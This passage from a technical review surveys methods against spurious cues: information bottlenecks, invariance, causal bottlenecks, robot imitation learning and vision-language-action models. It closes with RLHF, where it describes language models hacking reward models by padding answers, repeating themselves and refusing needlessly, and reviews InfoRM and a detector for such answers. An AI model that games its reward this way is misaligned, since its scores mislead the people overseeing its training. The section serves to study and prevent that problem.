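Marty and colleagues then trained ordinary networks on the full images. To find out which cue a network relied on, they shuffled one cue at a time across the test images and measured how far accuracy fell. In both scenarios the networks changed cues in the predicted order and at about the predicted amounts of data. They switched from colour to shape earlier when colour was less reliable, and switched away from shape later when watermarks were added. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The main difference from the theory was that the networks moved gradually from one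 cue to the next instead of switching at once.

The predicted and observed switching points agree impressively, but both come from the same kind of network. The predictions depend on how fast a network learns each cue separately, and the correlation shows that this is a good guide to what it does when the cues appear together. The correlation is weaker evidence that networks minimise description length in general, particularly since the experiments used small networks, simple images and cues that a designer could cleanly separate. Marty and colleagues expect real tasks, where many partly reliable cues overlap, to produce blends instead of clear switches.

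Simplicity does not reliably protect against spurious features. More data moves the network away from a spurious cue in the first scenario but towards one in the second. Marty and colleagues therefore suggest that limiting the training data can keep a network on the robust rule. To do this, a designer would have to find the safe range of data sizes, which requires knowing which cue is robust. There may also be no safe range, if the environment-specific rule becomes worthwhile before the robust rule does.

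Tuning a penalty on data like the training data does not solve this problem. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyzes ridge regression, which fits a linear model with a penalty on large weights. The paper proves that the penalty with the smallest error under training conditions lies in a range where strengthening the penalty increases the model's reliance on a spurious feature.

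### Comparing environments

In the two-cue example, nothing in the training data indicates that the spurious cue is the one that will change, but data from several environments can. Suppose the spurious cue is right 99% of the time in one environment and 91% in another, which still averages 95%, while the core cue is right 90% of the time in both. Under the invariance principle, the designer should use only features whose relation to the right answer is the same in every environment, which here means only the core cue.

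*Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2021) turns this into a third term for the information bottleneck. With D for the environment, T for the code and μ for the weight of the new term, the objective is to maximise

I(T;Y) − λ I(X;T) − μ I(Y;D|T)

The last term measures how much information the environment adds about the answer once the code is known. It is zero for the core cue and only 0.028 bits for the spurious cue, which carries 0.18 bits more about the answer than the core cue does. So μ must exceed 6.6 before a code with the core cue scores higher than a code with the spurious one. With no penalty on bits, μ must reach about 14 before the core cue alone scores higher than both cues together. Unless the environments differ a great deal, the result depends on someone choosing a large weight.

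Whether a limit removes a spurious cue also depends on how the network's answers are scored. If they are scored only as right or wrong, the best rule for using the cue is to copy it in both environments, so the cue looks invariant. The difference between the environments shows up only in the probabilities, which are 0.99 in one and 0.91 in the other.

Ahuja and colleagues prove for two situations that invariance and a bottleneck can each succeed where the other fails. Their combined method searches for the classifier with the lowest output entropy among those that are optimal in every training environment and keep the average error below a threshold.

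In the first case, the core features contain all the information the input has about the label. The label depends on which side of a flat boundary the core features fall, but a fixed share of labels is flipped in every environment. The input is a reversible linear mixture of core and spurious features, and in training the spurious features are a linear function of the core features plus bounded noise. Under these conditions, every solution with a bottleneck works in new environments, with or without the invariance requirement. Ordinary training and invariance alone both fail, because many classifiers that rely partly on spurious features make no extra mistakes in any training environment.

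The second situation is a regression problem, where the network predicts a number. The core features only partly explain that number, and the spurious features help to predict the rest. This resembles the example with the 95% cue. Here invariance works with or without a bottleneck, but a bottleneck alone fails. Combining the two is the only method that works in both situations.

The conditions are strict. In the classification problem, the core features must have a clear gap at the boundary, and every value they take in a new environment must have occurred in training. Ahuja and colleagues prove that if the core features can take new values, no deterministic method is guaranteed to succeed, because several boundaries fit the training data equally well but classify other data differently. The regression result requires more than twice as many training environments as the input has dimensions.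 For a single colour image of 84 × 84 pixels, that is over 42,000 environments.

In practice, Ahuja and colleagues replace entropy with the variance of the network's output, which is easier to compute, and approximate the invariance requirement with another penalty. The table gives the accuracy of each method in test environments, in per cent:

| Task | Ordinary training | Bottleneck | Invariance | Both |
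|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, shape determines the label | 60 | 72 | 61 | 72 |
| Coloured digits, colour predicts better in training | 17 | 50 | 67 | 68 |
| Wild animals (Terra Incognita) | 50 | 56 | 55 | 54 |
| Everyday objects (COCO) | 23 | 32 | 18 | 25 |

The results on both digit tasks match the theory. Where shape determines the label, the bottleneck accounts for the whole improvement. Where colour is the better cue in training and then reverses, the bottleneck only raises accuracy to 50%, which is no better than guessing, and the rest of the improvement comes from invariance. On the photographs, the bottleneck alone did better than the combination of the two. It also did better in an artificial test with six training environments, where its error rate was 2%, compared with 43% for the combination. Ahuja and colleagues attribute such results to the difficulty of balancing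 the two penalties. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) reports further experiments that support adding a bottleneck to invariance.

### When both repairs fail

Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found cases where combining invariance with an information bottleneck fails. In one of them, the core feature takes the values −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, and its sign gives the label. The spurious feature's sign also matches the label in training, but the feature takes only two values in each environment. Both features therefore predict the label perfectly in training, and both are invariant. The bottleneck selects the spurious feature because it has lower entropy (1 bit, compared with 2.58 for the core feature). In the test environment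 the spurious feature's sign is reversed, so the classifier gets every label wrong.

This is worse than the tie between two binary cues because the bottleneck here limits a linear score instead of the final decision. The score includes the difference between 2 and 4, even though the label does not depend on it. A limit on the final decision would count one bit for either feature. Limiting an internal code, as most neural methods do, can therefore push a network towards a spurious feature merely because that feature varies less than the core feature.

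Deng and Jia prove that ordinary training, invariance, the bottleneck, and the last two combined all fail whenever a flat boundary in the space of spurious features separates the training labels and those features have less entropy than the core features. Such a boundary is likely to exist when the spurious features have many dimensions and there are few environments, as is common with images.

Their method uses a person's judgement to identify spurious features. After training with a bottleneck, it finds the directions in the input that the classifier uses. It then makes two altered copies of an example, pushing those directions to opposite extremes and leaving everything else unchanged. If a person gives both copies the same label, the classifier was using spurious features, so the method deletes those directions and trains again. On a coloured-digit task in which colour reverses, this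 reached 60% accuracy, compared with 44% for invariance combined with a bottleneck and 20% for invariance alone. Ahuja and colleagues got 68% and 67% respectively from the latter two methods on a very similar task, which suggests that the results depend heavily on tuning. The approach works even with a single training environment, but it requires altered examples that a person can still recognise, which are hard to make for natural images.

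### Counting only causal information

A person who labels altered examples is reporting the result of an intervention. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, build interventions into the objective itself. They replace the information that a code T carries about the target Y with the information gained by setting T, and maximise

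I_c(Y|do(T)) − λ I(X;T)

The notation do(T) means that someone sets the value of T from outside instead of observing it. The new quantity is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y that results from setting T. An observer who sees a brake light come on learns that the driver is braking, but switching the light on by hand does not make the driver brake, so the light carries no causal information about braking. In the two-cue example, a spurious cue that has no effect on the right action scores zero, even if it predicts that action well.

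Usually nobody can carry out all these interventions, so Simoes and colleagues calculate their effects from ordinary observations. To do this, they need to have measured the confounders, the variables that influence both the input and the target. They compare cases with the same confounder values and then average over those values:

p(y|do(x)) = Σ_w p(w) p(y|x,w)

where w stands for the confounders. Their main example is a simulated population of mice with four possible mutations. Two of the mutations each raise body mass slightly and together raise it a lot, a third partly protects against the combination, and the fourth has no effect. The mice come from two strains, and the strain affects both body mass and how common the third and fourth mutations are. The fourth mutation therefore predicts body mass without changing it.

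Simoes and colleagues allowed a code with four values, one for each size of effect. An ordinary information bottleneck produced a code that depended on the fourth mutation and missed the protective effect of the third. The causal version found the correct grouping in 95% of runs, and in 98% of runs on a simpler task with a confounder, where the ordinary bottleneck failed again. The mouse task is the better test, because under the published equations for the simpler task, one combination of values needed for the calculation never occurs. Without a confounder, both methods found the same code.

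These success rates come from runs with the information penalty switched off. The only limit was the number of code values, which was the same for both methods, so changing the target from prediction to causal effect is what removed the useless mutation. With the penalty on, the code keeps less causal information, as intended, but there is no known correct answer to compare it with.

The method requires far more knowledge than an ordinary bottleneck. Someone has to identify and record the confounders, and the calculation fails if an important one is missing. So far it handles only variables with a few possible values. Its search can stop short of the best solution, so Simoes and colleagues ran it from several starting points. The method can also discard useful features. A symptom that accompanies a disease in every hospital is a reliable guide to treatment, but a causal bottleneck with the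 disease as its target would leave it out, because producing the symptom artificially would not cause the disease.

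## Imitation learning and robot policies that follow the wrong cue

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions, usually without a reward. Its best-known failure is causal confusion, in which the policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's actions but doesn't cause them. For example, a driving network may learn to brake whenever a dashboard light comes on because the light was on when the expert braked.

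### More input, worse driving

Besides the brake-light thought experiment, de Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained two networks of the same design to drive in a simulated city. Both saw the scene from above, and one also received the car's recent positions. That network predicted the expert's actions better on recordings kept out of training, but it drove only about half as far and had 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other network. Recent positions are useful for driving, but they also show what the expert was just doing.

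In experiments, de Haan and colleagues gave some policies the expert's previous action as an extra input. In Atari games, they printed it on the screen as a small symbol. All the policies had almost no error on held-out recordings, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the extra symbol predicted the expert's actions better than the policy without it but scored lower.

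Their remedy is to find out by experiment which inputs matter. With n input variables there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, too many to train a separate policy for each. So they train one network for all of them, hiding a random set of variables in each training example and giving the network a record of which ones are hidden. They then search for the best set in one of two ways. The agent can play whole episodes with different variables hidden and compare the total rewards, or it can ask the expert what to do in states where the candidate policies disagree most. A simple model with one weight per variable predicts how well each set will do, so the agent doesn't have to try them all.

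On two control tasks, the search found the true causes after tens of episodes. Another method, which learns by trial and error to match the expert's behaviour, needed about 1,500 episodes on one of them. In two of three Atari games, the search recovered all the performance lost to the misleading symbol. Asking the expert did not work in the Atari games.

Hiding variables only helps if the misleading cue and the useful information are in separate variables. De Haan and colleagues therefore compressed each game screen into 30 or 50 numbers meant to capture separate aspects of the scene. When they mixed the variables of one control task, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) also hides misleading inputs, but identifies them by varying the system's starting state. This method needs no reward or further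 expert queries, though the experiments cover only pole balancing and a simple reaching task.

### Copying the previous action

The previous action is a misleading cue in many imitation tasks, even when it isn't displayed on the screen. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, give the example of a car waiting at a red light. The expert brakes in every frame until the light turns green, then drives off. A policy that repeats the previous action gets only one frame of the recording wrong, but when it controls the car, it keeps braking after the light turns green.

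Suppose the driver brakes half the time and switches between braking and not braking once every 50 frames, always because the light has changed. The previous action then predicts the next one correctly 98% of the time and carries 0.86 bits about it, while the traffic light always predicts it correctly and carries 1 bit. Following either cue takes one bit, so a penalty on policy complexity does not favour copying the previous action. The network will still learn to copy if that is easier to learn, because copying gives the wrong action in only 2% of frames.

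A natural remedy is to remove all information about the previous action from the network's internal code. But the light itself reveals the previous action 98% of the time, so this would remove the light too. Wen and colleagues remove only what the current action does not already reveal. A second network, the adversary, tries to predict the previous action from the code Z and the current action A, while the encoder learns to make it fail. In effect the encoder maximises

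H(A_prev | Z, A)

In the example, a code that holds the state of the light adds no information once the current action is known, while a code that holds the previous action adds 0.14 bits. The method penalises only those 0.14 bits, so it limits information about one named variable.

Wen and colleagues tested this on six simulated robots whose policies saw joint positions from two successive moments, but no velocities. They also tried an ordinary information bottleneck, using the variational bound, with and without the adversary. The table gives average rewards over five training runs:

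| Method | Ant | Hopper | Humanoid | Reacher | Walker | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 1,750 | 293 | 565 | −64 | 592 | 820 |
| Bottleneck alone | 2,030 | 473 | 638 | −70 | 962 | 1,260 |
| Targeted removal alone | 1,970 | 683 | 696 | −57 | 929 | 1,260 |
| Both | 2,150 | 1,086 | 671 | −54 | 1,296 | 1,250 |
| Expert | 2,348 | 1,780 | 4,963 | −10 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

The untargeted bottleneck improves on plain imitation for five of the six robots, and on four of them its difference from targeted removal is within the spread between runs. Wen and colleagues call the targeted adversary the most important component, but the evidence for this comes mainly from Hopper and Reacher. Combining a bottleneck with an adversary trained to remove all information about the previous action did worse than plain imitation on Ant and Half-cheetah.

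On Hopper, Wen and colleagues found that after targeted removal, the code no longer helped to predict the previous action once the current action was known. They did not report the same measurement for the bottleneck alone, so the reason for its success is less clear. The network trained with targeted removal had ten times the error of plain imitation in predicting the expert's next action, yet it earned more than twice the reward. A designer who chose between these two policies by their error on held-out recordings would therefore pick the one that earned less reward.

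Their method brought no significant improvement with camera images. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, report a network design that does reduce copying with images, including in simulated driving. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) keeps the network unchanged and reweights the training examples according to how the expert's actions vary over time. If each frame in which the driver switches counted 25 times as much, copying the previous action would be wrong in a third of the weighted examples instead of 2%.

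### When the scene gives away the instruction

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "open the drawer", and output movements. Developers build them on models already trained on images and text, hoping they will follow new instructions, but the movements often don't depend on the instruction.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, trace this to the recorded demonstrations. Each demonstration contains many different images and actions but only one instruction, and the scene is usually enough to predict that instruction. If a drawer is in view, for example, the instruction is probably to open or close it.

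Let V be the image, L the instruction and A the expert's action. Imitation training minimises the log loss, the average of −log π(a|v,ℓ). The lowest possible loss is H(A|V,L) for a policy that uses both inputs and H(A|V) for one that ignores the instruction. The difference is

H(A|V) − H(A|V,L) = I(A;L|V) = H(L|V) − H(L|V,A) ≤ H(L|V)

so a policy that ignores language loses at most the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the robot has seen the scene. If every scene makes one of two instructions 99% likely, the loss is at most 0.08 bits per action. The bound applies only to conditions like those in training. When someone gives the other instruction in a familiar scene, the policy may carry out the wrong task every time.

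Whether an information limit makes this worse depends on which information it restricts. Suppose the two instructions are equally common and call for different actions, and the right action earns a reward of 1. Following the instruction and following the scene each take one bit, so a penalty on policy complexity still slightly favors following the instruction. But InfoBot penalizes information about the goal, which here would be I(A;L|V), and this is zero for a policy that follows the scene. That penalty therefore pushes the policy toward the shortcut, and when λ is above 0.22 per nat, the best policy ignores the instruction completely.

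Xu and colleagues' remedy, BayesVLA, splits the policy in two:

π(a|v,ℓ) ∝ π_p(a|v) p(ℓ|v,a)

The first factor describes which actions make sense in the scene, and the second how well each action fits the instruction. They train the first part without language, freeze it, and train the second on other recordings. Since the first part already uses the scene, they argue, the second can improve mainly by using the instruction. (The second part still receives image features, so the design does not rule out a shortcut.)

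*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two stages but continues to train the whole network in the second. Xu and colleagues tested it on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that either moves the objects or changes which object is requested in a familiar scene. Two earlier models, OpenVLA and π0, succeeded in neither case. A newer model, π0.5, succeeded about 20% of the time with moved objects and 1% with new requests. LangForce, which trains the policy to make its actions more informative about the instruction, reached 21% on new requests but only 7% with moved objects. Xu and colleagues suspect that it relied so heavily on language that it neglected the scene. The best version of APT reached 27% on one test and 28% on the other.

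### Removing task cues from what the robot sees

Compressing the image can increase the information that the instruction adds, although the analysis behind BayesVLA claims it cannot. If the background reveals the task, the instruction adds nothing to the full image, but it may add one bit to a code that omits the background. This is a reason to remove such cues from the visual side of the network.

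Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, call their version task scrubbing. During training, a small classifier tries to identify the task from the visual features alone, while the visual part of the network learns to make the classifier fail. In their main test, they trained robots on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. The table shows percentages before and after scrubbing, averaged over three training runs:

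| Model | Success with swapped angles | Attempts at the task that matches the angle | Success with the original angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
| MiniVLA | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 | 50 → 44 |
| π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

The differences between the untreated models show that the recordings alone do not determine which cue a policy follows. SmolVLA never attempted the wrong task, although it is much smaller than π0 and learned from the same data. When Gerigk and colleagues replaced the vision-language part of SmolVLA, some versions did take the shortcut. The bound on the loss explains why ignoring language adds little to the training loss, but it does not predict which networks will ignore it.

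Scrubbing did not remove the cue, since a new classifier trained after the policy was finished could still identify the task from the visual features. Gerigk and colleagues conclude that these features kept shifting during training, which made the instruction the more stable signal. The network still stores the cue but relies on it less. They also tried a simpler method, penalising attention to the image. This worked nearly as well for SmolVLA, but π0 succeeded only 3% of the time with swapped angles and still attempted the wrong task 68% of the time.

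On a real robot, cup colour and a towel in the background both indicated where the cup should go. Before scrubbing, one version of SmolVLA followed those cues in every trial where they were swapped. After scrubbing, it never followed them and always succeeded. This result comes from a single training run.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces DILL, a method that uses a prediction of the future to select what information the network keeps. DILL first trains two video encoders. One learns to give a clip the same code when the camera angle, background or image quality changes, and the other learns to recognise those changes whatever the clip shows. A penalty discourages overlap between the two codes. The robot's policy then learns to predict the first encoder's code for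 the next moments of the task, and chooses its actions from that prediction and a description of the present scene.

In a similar test with swapped camera angles, success rose from 0 to 58%, and a score for doing the task associated with the angle fell from 0.73 to 0.05. Predicting the future with an ordinary video encoder left success at 0 and the score at 0.65, so what is predicted matters more than prediction itself. A real-robot test supports this, since DILL raised success with swapped cues from 30% to 80%, and a version that used the code for the present instead of the future reached 83%. Predicting the future helped a little when the image changed in other ways.

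To test whether much of DILL's benefit came from the altered training videos, Kim and colleagues trained an ordinary policy on the same videos. Both policies succeeded about 82% of the time under normal conditions. With changes in camera, lighting, background or image noise, the ordinary policy's success rate fell to 38% and DILL's to 69%.

### Changing the demonstrations

In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) change the training data but not the network. They study three mistakes: reaching for whatever is near the wrist camera, doing the usual thing with a familiar object when instructed to do something else, and lifting the gripper after it has closed on nothing.

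In their analysis, a shortcut is a cue C that, once known, leaves almost no further information about the decision D to be gained from the proper evidence E, so I(D;E|C) is close to zero. This can happen because the cue and the evidence always agree, or because the decision never varies, as when every recorded grasp ends in a lift. Adding more demonstrations of the same kind doesn't help in either case.

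PerturBot inserts distracting objects into the wrist camera's images, away from the hand's path so that the recorded movement is still correct. In some examples, it replaces short instructions with detailed descriptions of the object and the movement. It also adds pieces of random and failed movements, labelled with what the robot actually does in them.

Liu and colleagues compared these changes with more generic ones, using π0.5 on 50 real pick-and-place layouts. Separate trials measured how often the robot reached for a distracting object:

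| Training | Success | Reached for the distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations | 42% | 68% |
| Image noise and dropout | 44% | 60% |
| Twice as many demonstrations | 48% | 66% |
| No wrist camera | 26% | 12% |
| PerturBot | 84% | 20% |

Removing the wrist camera nearly eliminated the distraction but also removed information the robot needed for grasping. When Liu and colleagues placed the distracting objects at random, sometimes in the path of the hand, the robot succeeded 40% of the time, because the recorded movement was no longer always correct. PerturBot also reduced the rate of lifting after an empty grasp from 82% to 24%.

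Editing a policy's inputs in pairs can reveal shortcuts without running the robot. One edit, such as adding an object out of the way, should leave the action unchanged, and the other, such as naming a different target, should change it. A policy must respond correctly to both to score well, so it can't do so by ignoring an input. Across 36 trained policies, this score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with avoiding shortcut failures on the robot, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success.

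### Gaze and trial runs

Human experts also show what matters by where they look. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of people playing 15 Atari games and driving in a simulator. For each image, they built a map that is bright where the person looked at that moment and shortly before and after. An extra term in the training loss pushes the network's strongest activity towards the bright regions, and the trained policy runs without an eye tracker.

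On the ordinary games, this raised scores by an average of 13% over plain imitation. On versions that print the previous action on the screen as a symbol, which players have no reason to look at, it raised scores by 27%, compared with 13% for the best other method that adds a similar loss term. The abstract's figure of 179% compares such improvements with one another, not the scores. In driving, the method improved the score by about 8% on both familiar and new routes.

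Gaze shows where the useful information is, but not which property of the object matters. If a cup's colour is misleading but its shape is useful, a person's gaze on the cup doesn't show which of the two to rely on. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also note that their method isn't designed for copying that arises from a sequence of images, where the misleading cue has no single place on the screen.

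Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, apply de Haan and colleagues' search over possible causes to a simulated two-armed robot. The robot had to pick up a red cube and pass it from one hand to the other. Six other cubes always lay in the same places during training and were removed for the test. An ordinary policy succeeded 89% of the time with the extra cubes and 23% without them. With the search, which they call Causal-ACT, the success rates were 96% and 82%.

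They apply the search directly to about 150,000 image features and argue that the features need not represent separate causes. Their proof shows that the rule from the true causes to the action is identifiable even if the causes influence one another. But when one feature mixes several things, hiding it may also remove useful information, and the proof does not rule this out. The experiment may have been favourable, since the extra cubes never moved. Hiding randomly chosen features already gave 48%, so part of the gain came from training with hidden features rather than finding the right ones.

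### What each remedy needs to know

An information bottleneck requires the least from the designer, who sets a penalty λ on information and need not say which cue is misleading. But λ is hard to choose, because the wrong policy can have the lower error on held-out recordings. Wen and colleagues' adversary requires the designer to name the variable to remove. Scrubbing requires only a task label for each recording, but it suppresses every visual feature that identifies the task, including useful ones. Gerigk and colleagues tested scrubbing on pairs of tasks and chose its strength for each model partly by success with the swapped cues, a test that a designer would not normally have.

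DILL and PerturBot depend on knowing which changes leave the right action unchanged. Kim and colleagues point out that a background may be irrelevant in one task but matter in another, and that their method does not cover misleading patterns in the wording of instructions or the layout of objects. Causal-ACT needs a way to score trial runs, and these runs are easy to do in a simulator but may be dangerous on a road.

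More varied training data works best when the variation includes the conditions the robot will meet. Chen and colleagues also trained their ordinary policy with extra cubes that varied randomly in number, colour and position. Its success rate without extra cubes ranged from 34%, when training always included six, to 91%, when every number from one to six was equally common. Causal-ACT reached 82%. Asking an expert what to do in states that the policy itself reaches also adds variety. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, 1,000 of these queries raised the Walker's reward to 2,170, compared with 1,296 for their own method.

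Wen and colleagues' table is the only direct comparison here between an ordinary information bottleneck and targeted removal, and it covers robots that sense joint positions, not camera images. None of these papers on scrubbing, DILL, PerturBot, gaze or Causal-ACT includes an information bottleneck in its main comparisons. The closest substitutes are Liu and colleagues' image noise and Gerigk and colleagues' penalty on attention, but neither penalizes the number of bits that pass through the network. We also can't rank scrubbing and DILL by their success rates, because these come from different models and tasks. A fair test would be to train one model on the same recordings with each method, and to set the strength of each without looking at the swapped cues. Gerigk and colleagues list finding a reliable way to set the strength of scrubbing under that condition as an open problem.

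## Reward models and language-model training

Language models also start by learning to imitate, first by predicting text and then by copying good answers to sample requests. But people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not have written either, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this ability. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

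Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

A lead of one point corresponds to a probability of 73%, and a lead of three points to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and it can use any features of the text to do this.

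Length is the usual example of a spurious feature. People tend to prefer detailed answers, which are longer, so a reward model can predict many of their choices by counting words. This does little harm while length and detail go together, but the language model can learn to add words without adding detail, and its score then keeps rising while its answers get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking. In one experiment in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary training against a reward model doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or pieces of words). Rescaling the rewards to counter this kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the model's score on a chat benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8, so the improvement did not require longer answers.

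### The KL penalty

To keep the language model from drifting too far in pursuit of a flawed score, developers usually add a penalty for departing from the model they started with. With x for the prompt, y for the answer and π_ref for the starting model, the usual objective, which Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) set out in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, is to maximise

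E[r(x,y)] − λ E[D(π(·|x)‖π_ref(·|x))]

This is the free energy that Ortega and colleagues derived for a bounded-rational agent, with the starting model as the default behaviour. So the best policy again multiplies each answer's default probability by exp(r(x,y)/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one.

The resemblance is purely mathematical. A language model does the same amount of computation for each token however far training has moved it from its starting point, so the penalty does not measure how much computation an answer takes.

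The penalty limits how much the probabilities of answers can change, but exploiting a bias such as length takes only a small change. Suppose the starting model writes a long answer half the time, and the reward model scores long answers one point too high. At λ = 0.5, the share of long answers rises to 88%, a change of 0.47 bits per answer. Always writing the long answer would take one bit. Drawing 35 answers from the starting model and keeping the longest takes 3.7 bits, the same as for the numbered balls in Ortega and Braun's urn. These are small amounts for a text of several hundred words, so a penalty weak enough to allow real improvement can easily allow padding too.

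The penalty also does not limit what information the policy uses from the prompt. The default is different for every prompt, so a policy identical to the starting model receives no penalty, even if its answers depend on almost every word of the prompt. Policy complexity instead measures divergence from a single default shared by all situations.

Giving every prompt its own default also makes a prompt's rarity irrelevant, because the objective splits into a separate problem for each prompt. With a shared default, a special response has to gain more the rarer its situation is. If the starting model gives an answer a probability of 0.001, that answer becomes as likely as all the others together once it scores 6.9λ more than they do. This threshold is the same whether the prompt makes up half the training data or comes up once in a billion times.

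### A bottleneck inside the reward model

In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) try to improve the score itself by limiting the information that the reward model uses. A language model turns the prompt and answer into a noisy code like those in the neural policies, and a small network turns the code into a score. In their later experiments, the code has 128 or 256 numbers.

Let X be the texts, Z their codes and Y the human choice. InfoRM maximises

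I(Z;Y) − λ I(X;Z|Y)

The second term is the information the codes contain about the texts beyond what they reveal about the choice. Because the codes come from the texts alone, it equals I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y). The objective is therefore the ordinary information bottleneck with λ/(1 + λ) in place of λ.

Training again uses the variational bound. For each pair, with w for the preferred answer and l for the rejected one, it maximises

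log σ(g(z_w) − g(z_l)) − λ [D(p(z|x_w)‖q) + D(p(z|x_l)‖q)]

where g is the scoring network, σ is the Bradley–Terry function and q is a standard normal distribution. A λ of 0.1 worked best for Llama2-7B in the later experiments. That is a strong penalty. Guessing loses 0.69 nats per pair and perfect prediction loses nothing, so at this λ it can never be worth spending more than 6.9 nats, or 10 bits, on the two codes together.

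In the first tests, a larger "gold" reward model replaced human labelers. Miao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, sometimes after reversing 25% of them to imitate disagreement between people, and then trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters to maximize each one's score. With a standard reward model, this score kept rising while the gold score eventually fell, especially when some labels had been reversed. Both scores kept rising with InfoRM.

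### Measuring how unusual an answer is

Miao and colleagues also noticed that hacked answers have unusual codes. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, develop this into a second penalty and a detector. They compute the codes of answers from the starting model, find their mean m and covariance matrix Σ, and measure how far the code z of a new answer lies from them:

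D_M(z) = √((z − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m))

The Mahalanobis distance measures distance in standard deviations. If normal answers have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of 0.5 is half a standard deviation in the first and five in the second. Ordinary distance is 0.5 for both shifts, and it did not separate hacked answers from normal ones.

GPT-4 decided which answers were hacked by checking for heavy repetition, needless refusals and irrelevant material. For example, one answer to a question about odd Christmas traditions lists a few customs and then wishes the reader a happy holiday several times. The answers that GPT-4 marked as hacked lay far from the normal ones for all four language models tested and on all 15 datasets. Outliers in a standard reward model's internal signals were not a reliable sign of hacking.

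The new penalty, called IBL, subtracts a multiple of this distance from the reward:

r(x,y) − γ D_M(z)

Unlike the KL penalty, InfoRM's penalty ignores any rewording that leaves the code (the reward model's compressed representation of a response) unchanged, so the language model has more freedom to change its style. It also cannot detect a problem that the code leaves out. Miao and colleagues prove that the penalty is equivalent to planning for the worst reward function consistent with the training data. The proof assumes that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, but InfoRM computes its score with a network that may be nonlinear.

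The detector, called MOP, is the share of answers whose distance is greater than that expected for 99% of normal answers. If the codes of normal answers follow a normal distribution with 128 dimensions, a typical one lies at a distance of about 11.3 and the 1% threshold is about 13.0. Miao and colleagues remove extreme normal answers before fitting the distribution and transform the codes to make hacked answers stand out more, so the 1% is not an exact false-alarm rate. During training with a standard reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Stopping at that point gave better results than training with a KL penalty.

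A detector like this flags unusual answers, but a greatly improved language model may also write them. Low MOP values are also weak evidence that IBL works, because IBL directly penalises the distance that MOP is based on.

### Results and judges

The main experiments covered four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Miao and colleagues trained the reward models on people's choices between answers to prompts that tested either helpfulness or harmlessness. GPT-4 then compared the trained language models' answers on four test sets, judging each pair twice with the order reversed. Models trained with InfoRM won 41% to 76% of comparisons against models trained with a standard reward model and no KL penalty, and lost 5% to 20%, depending on the language model and the test set.

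A standard reward model with a KL penalty is the more realistic competitor. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that InfoRM won and lost against it, and the rest were ties:

| Language model | Helpfulness, InfoRM alone | Helpfulness, with IBL | Harmlessness, InfoRM alone | Harmlessness, with IBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64 to 10 | 66 to 10 | 35 to 28 | 43 to 16 |
| Llama3-8B | 63 to 12 | 71 to 7 | 25 to 27 | 42 to 19 |
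| Mistral-7B | 71 to 9 | 76 to 9 | 38 to 33 | 45 to 20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62 to 15 | 65 to 11 | 30 to 38 | 34 to 27 |

On helpfulness, InfoRM alone clearly beats the standard method. On harmlessness, it does about as well as the standard method, and it has a consistent advantage only when IBL is added. Miao and colleagues found that some hacking remained on the harmlessness prompts when they used InfoRM alone. GPT-4 both judged the winners and identified the hacked answers, so any systematic errors it makes could affect both kinds of evidence.

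InfoRM predicts human choices better than a standard reward model mainly on unfamiliar data. For Llama2-7B, InfoRM was 73.7% accurate on the test split of the helpfulness data, and the standard model was 73.6% accurate. On RewardBench, a collection of comparisons from other sources, their accuracies were 68.7% and 64.9%.

### Can a bottleneck remove length bias?

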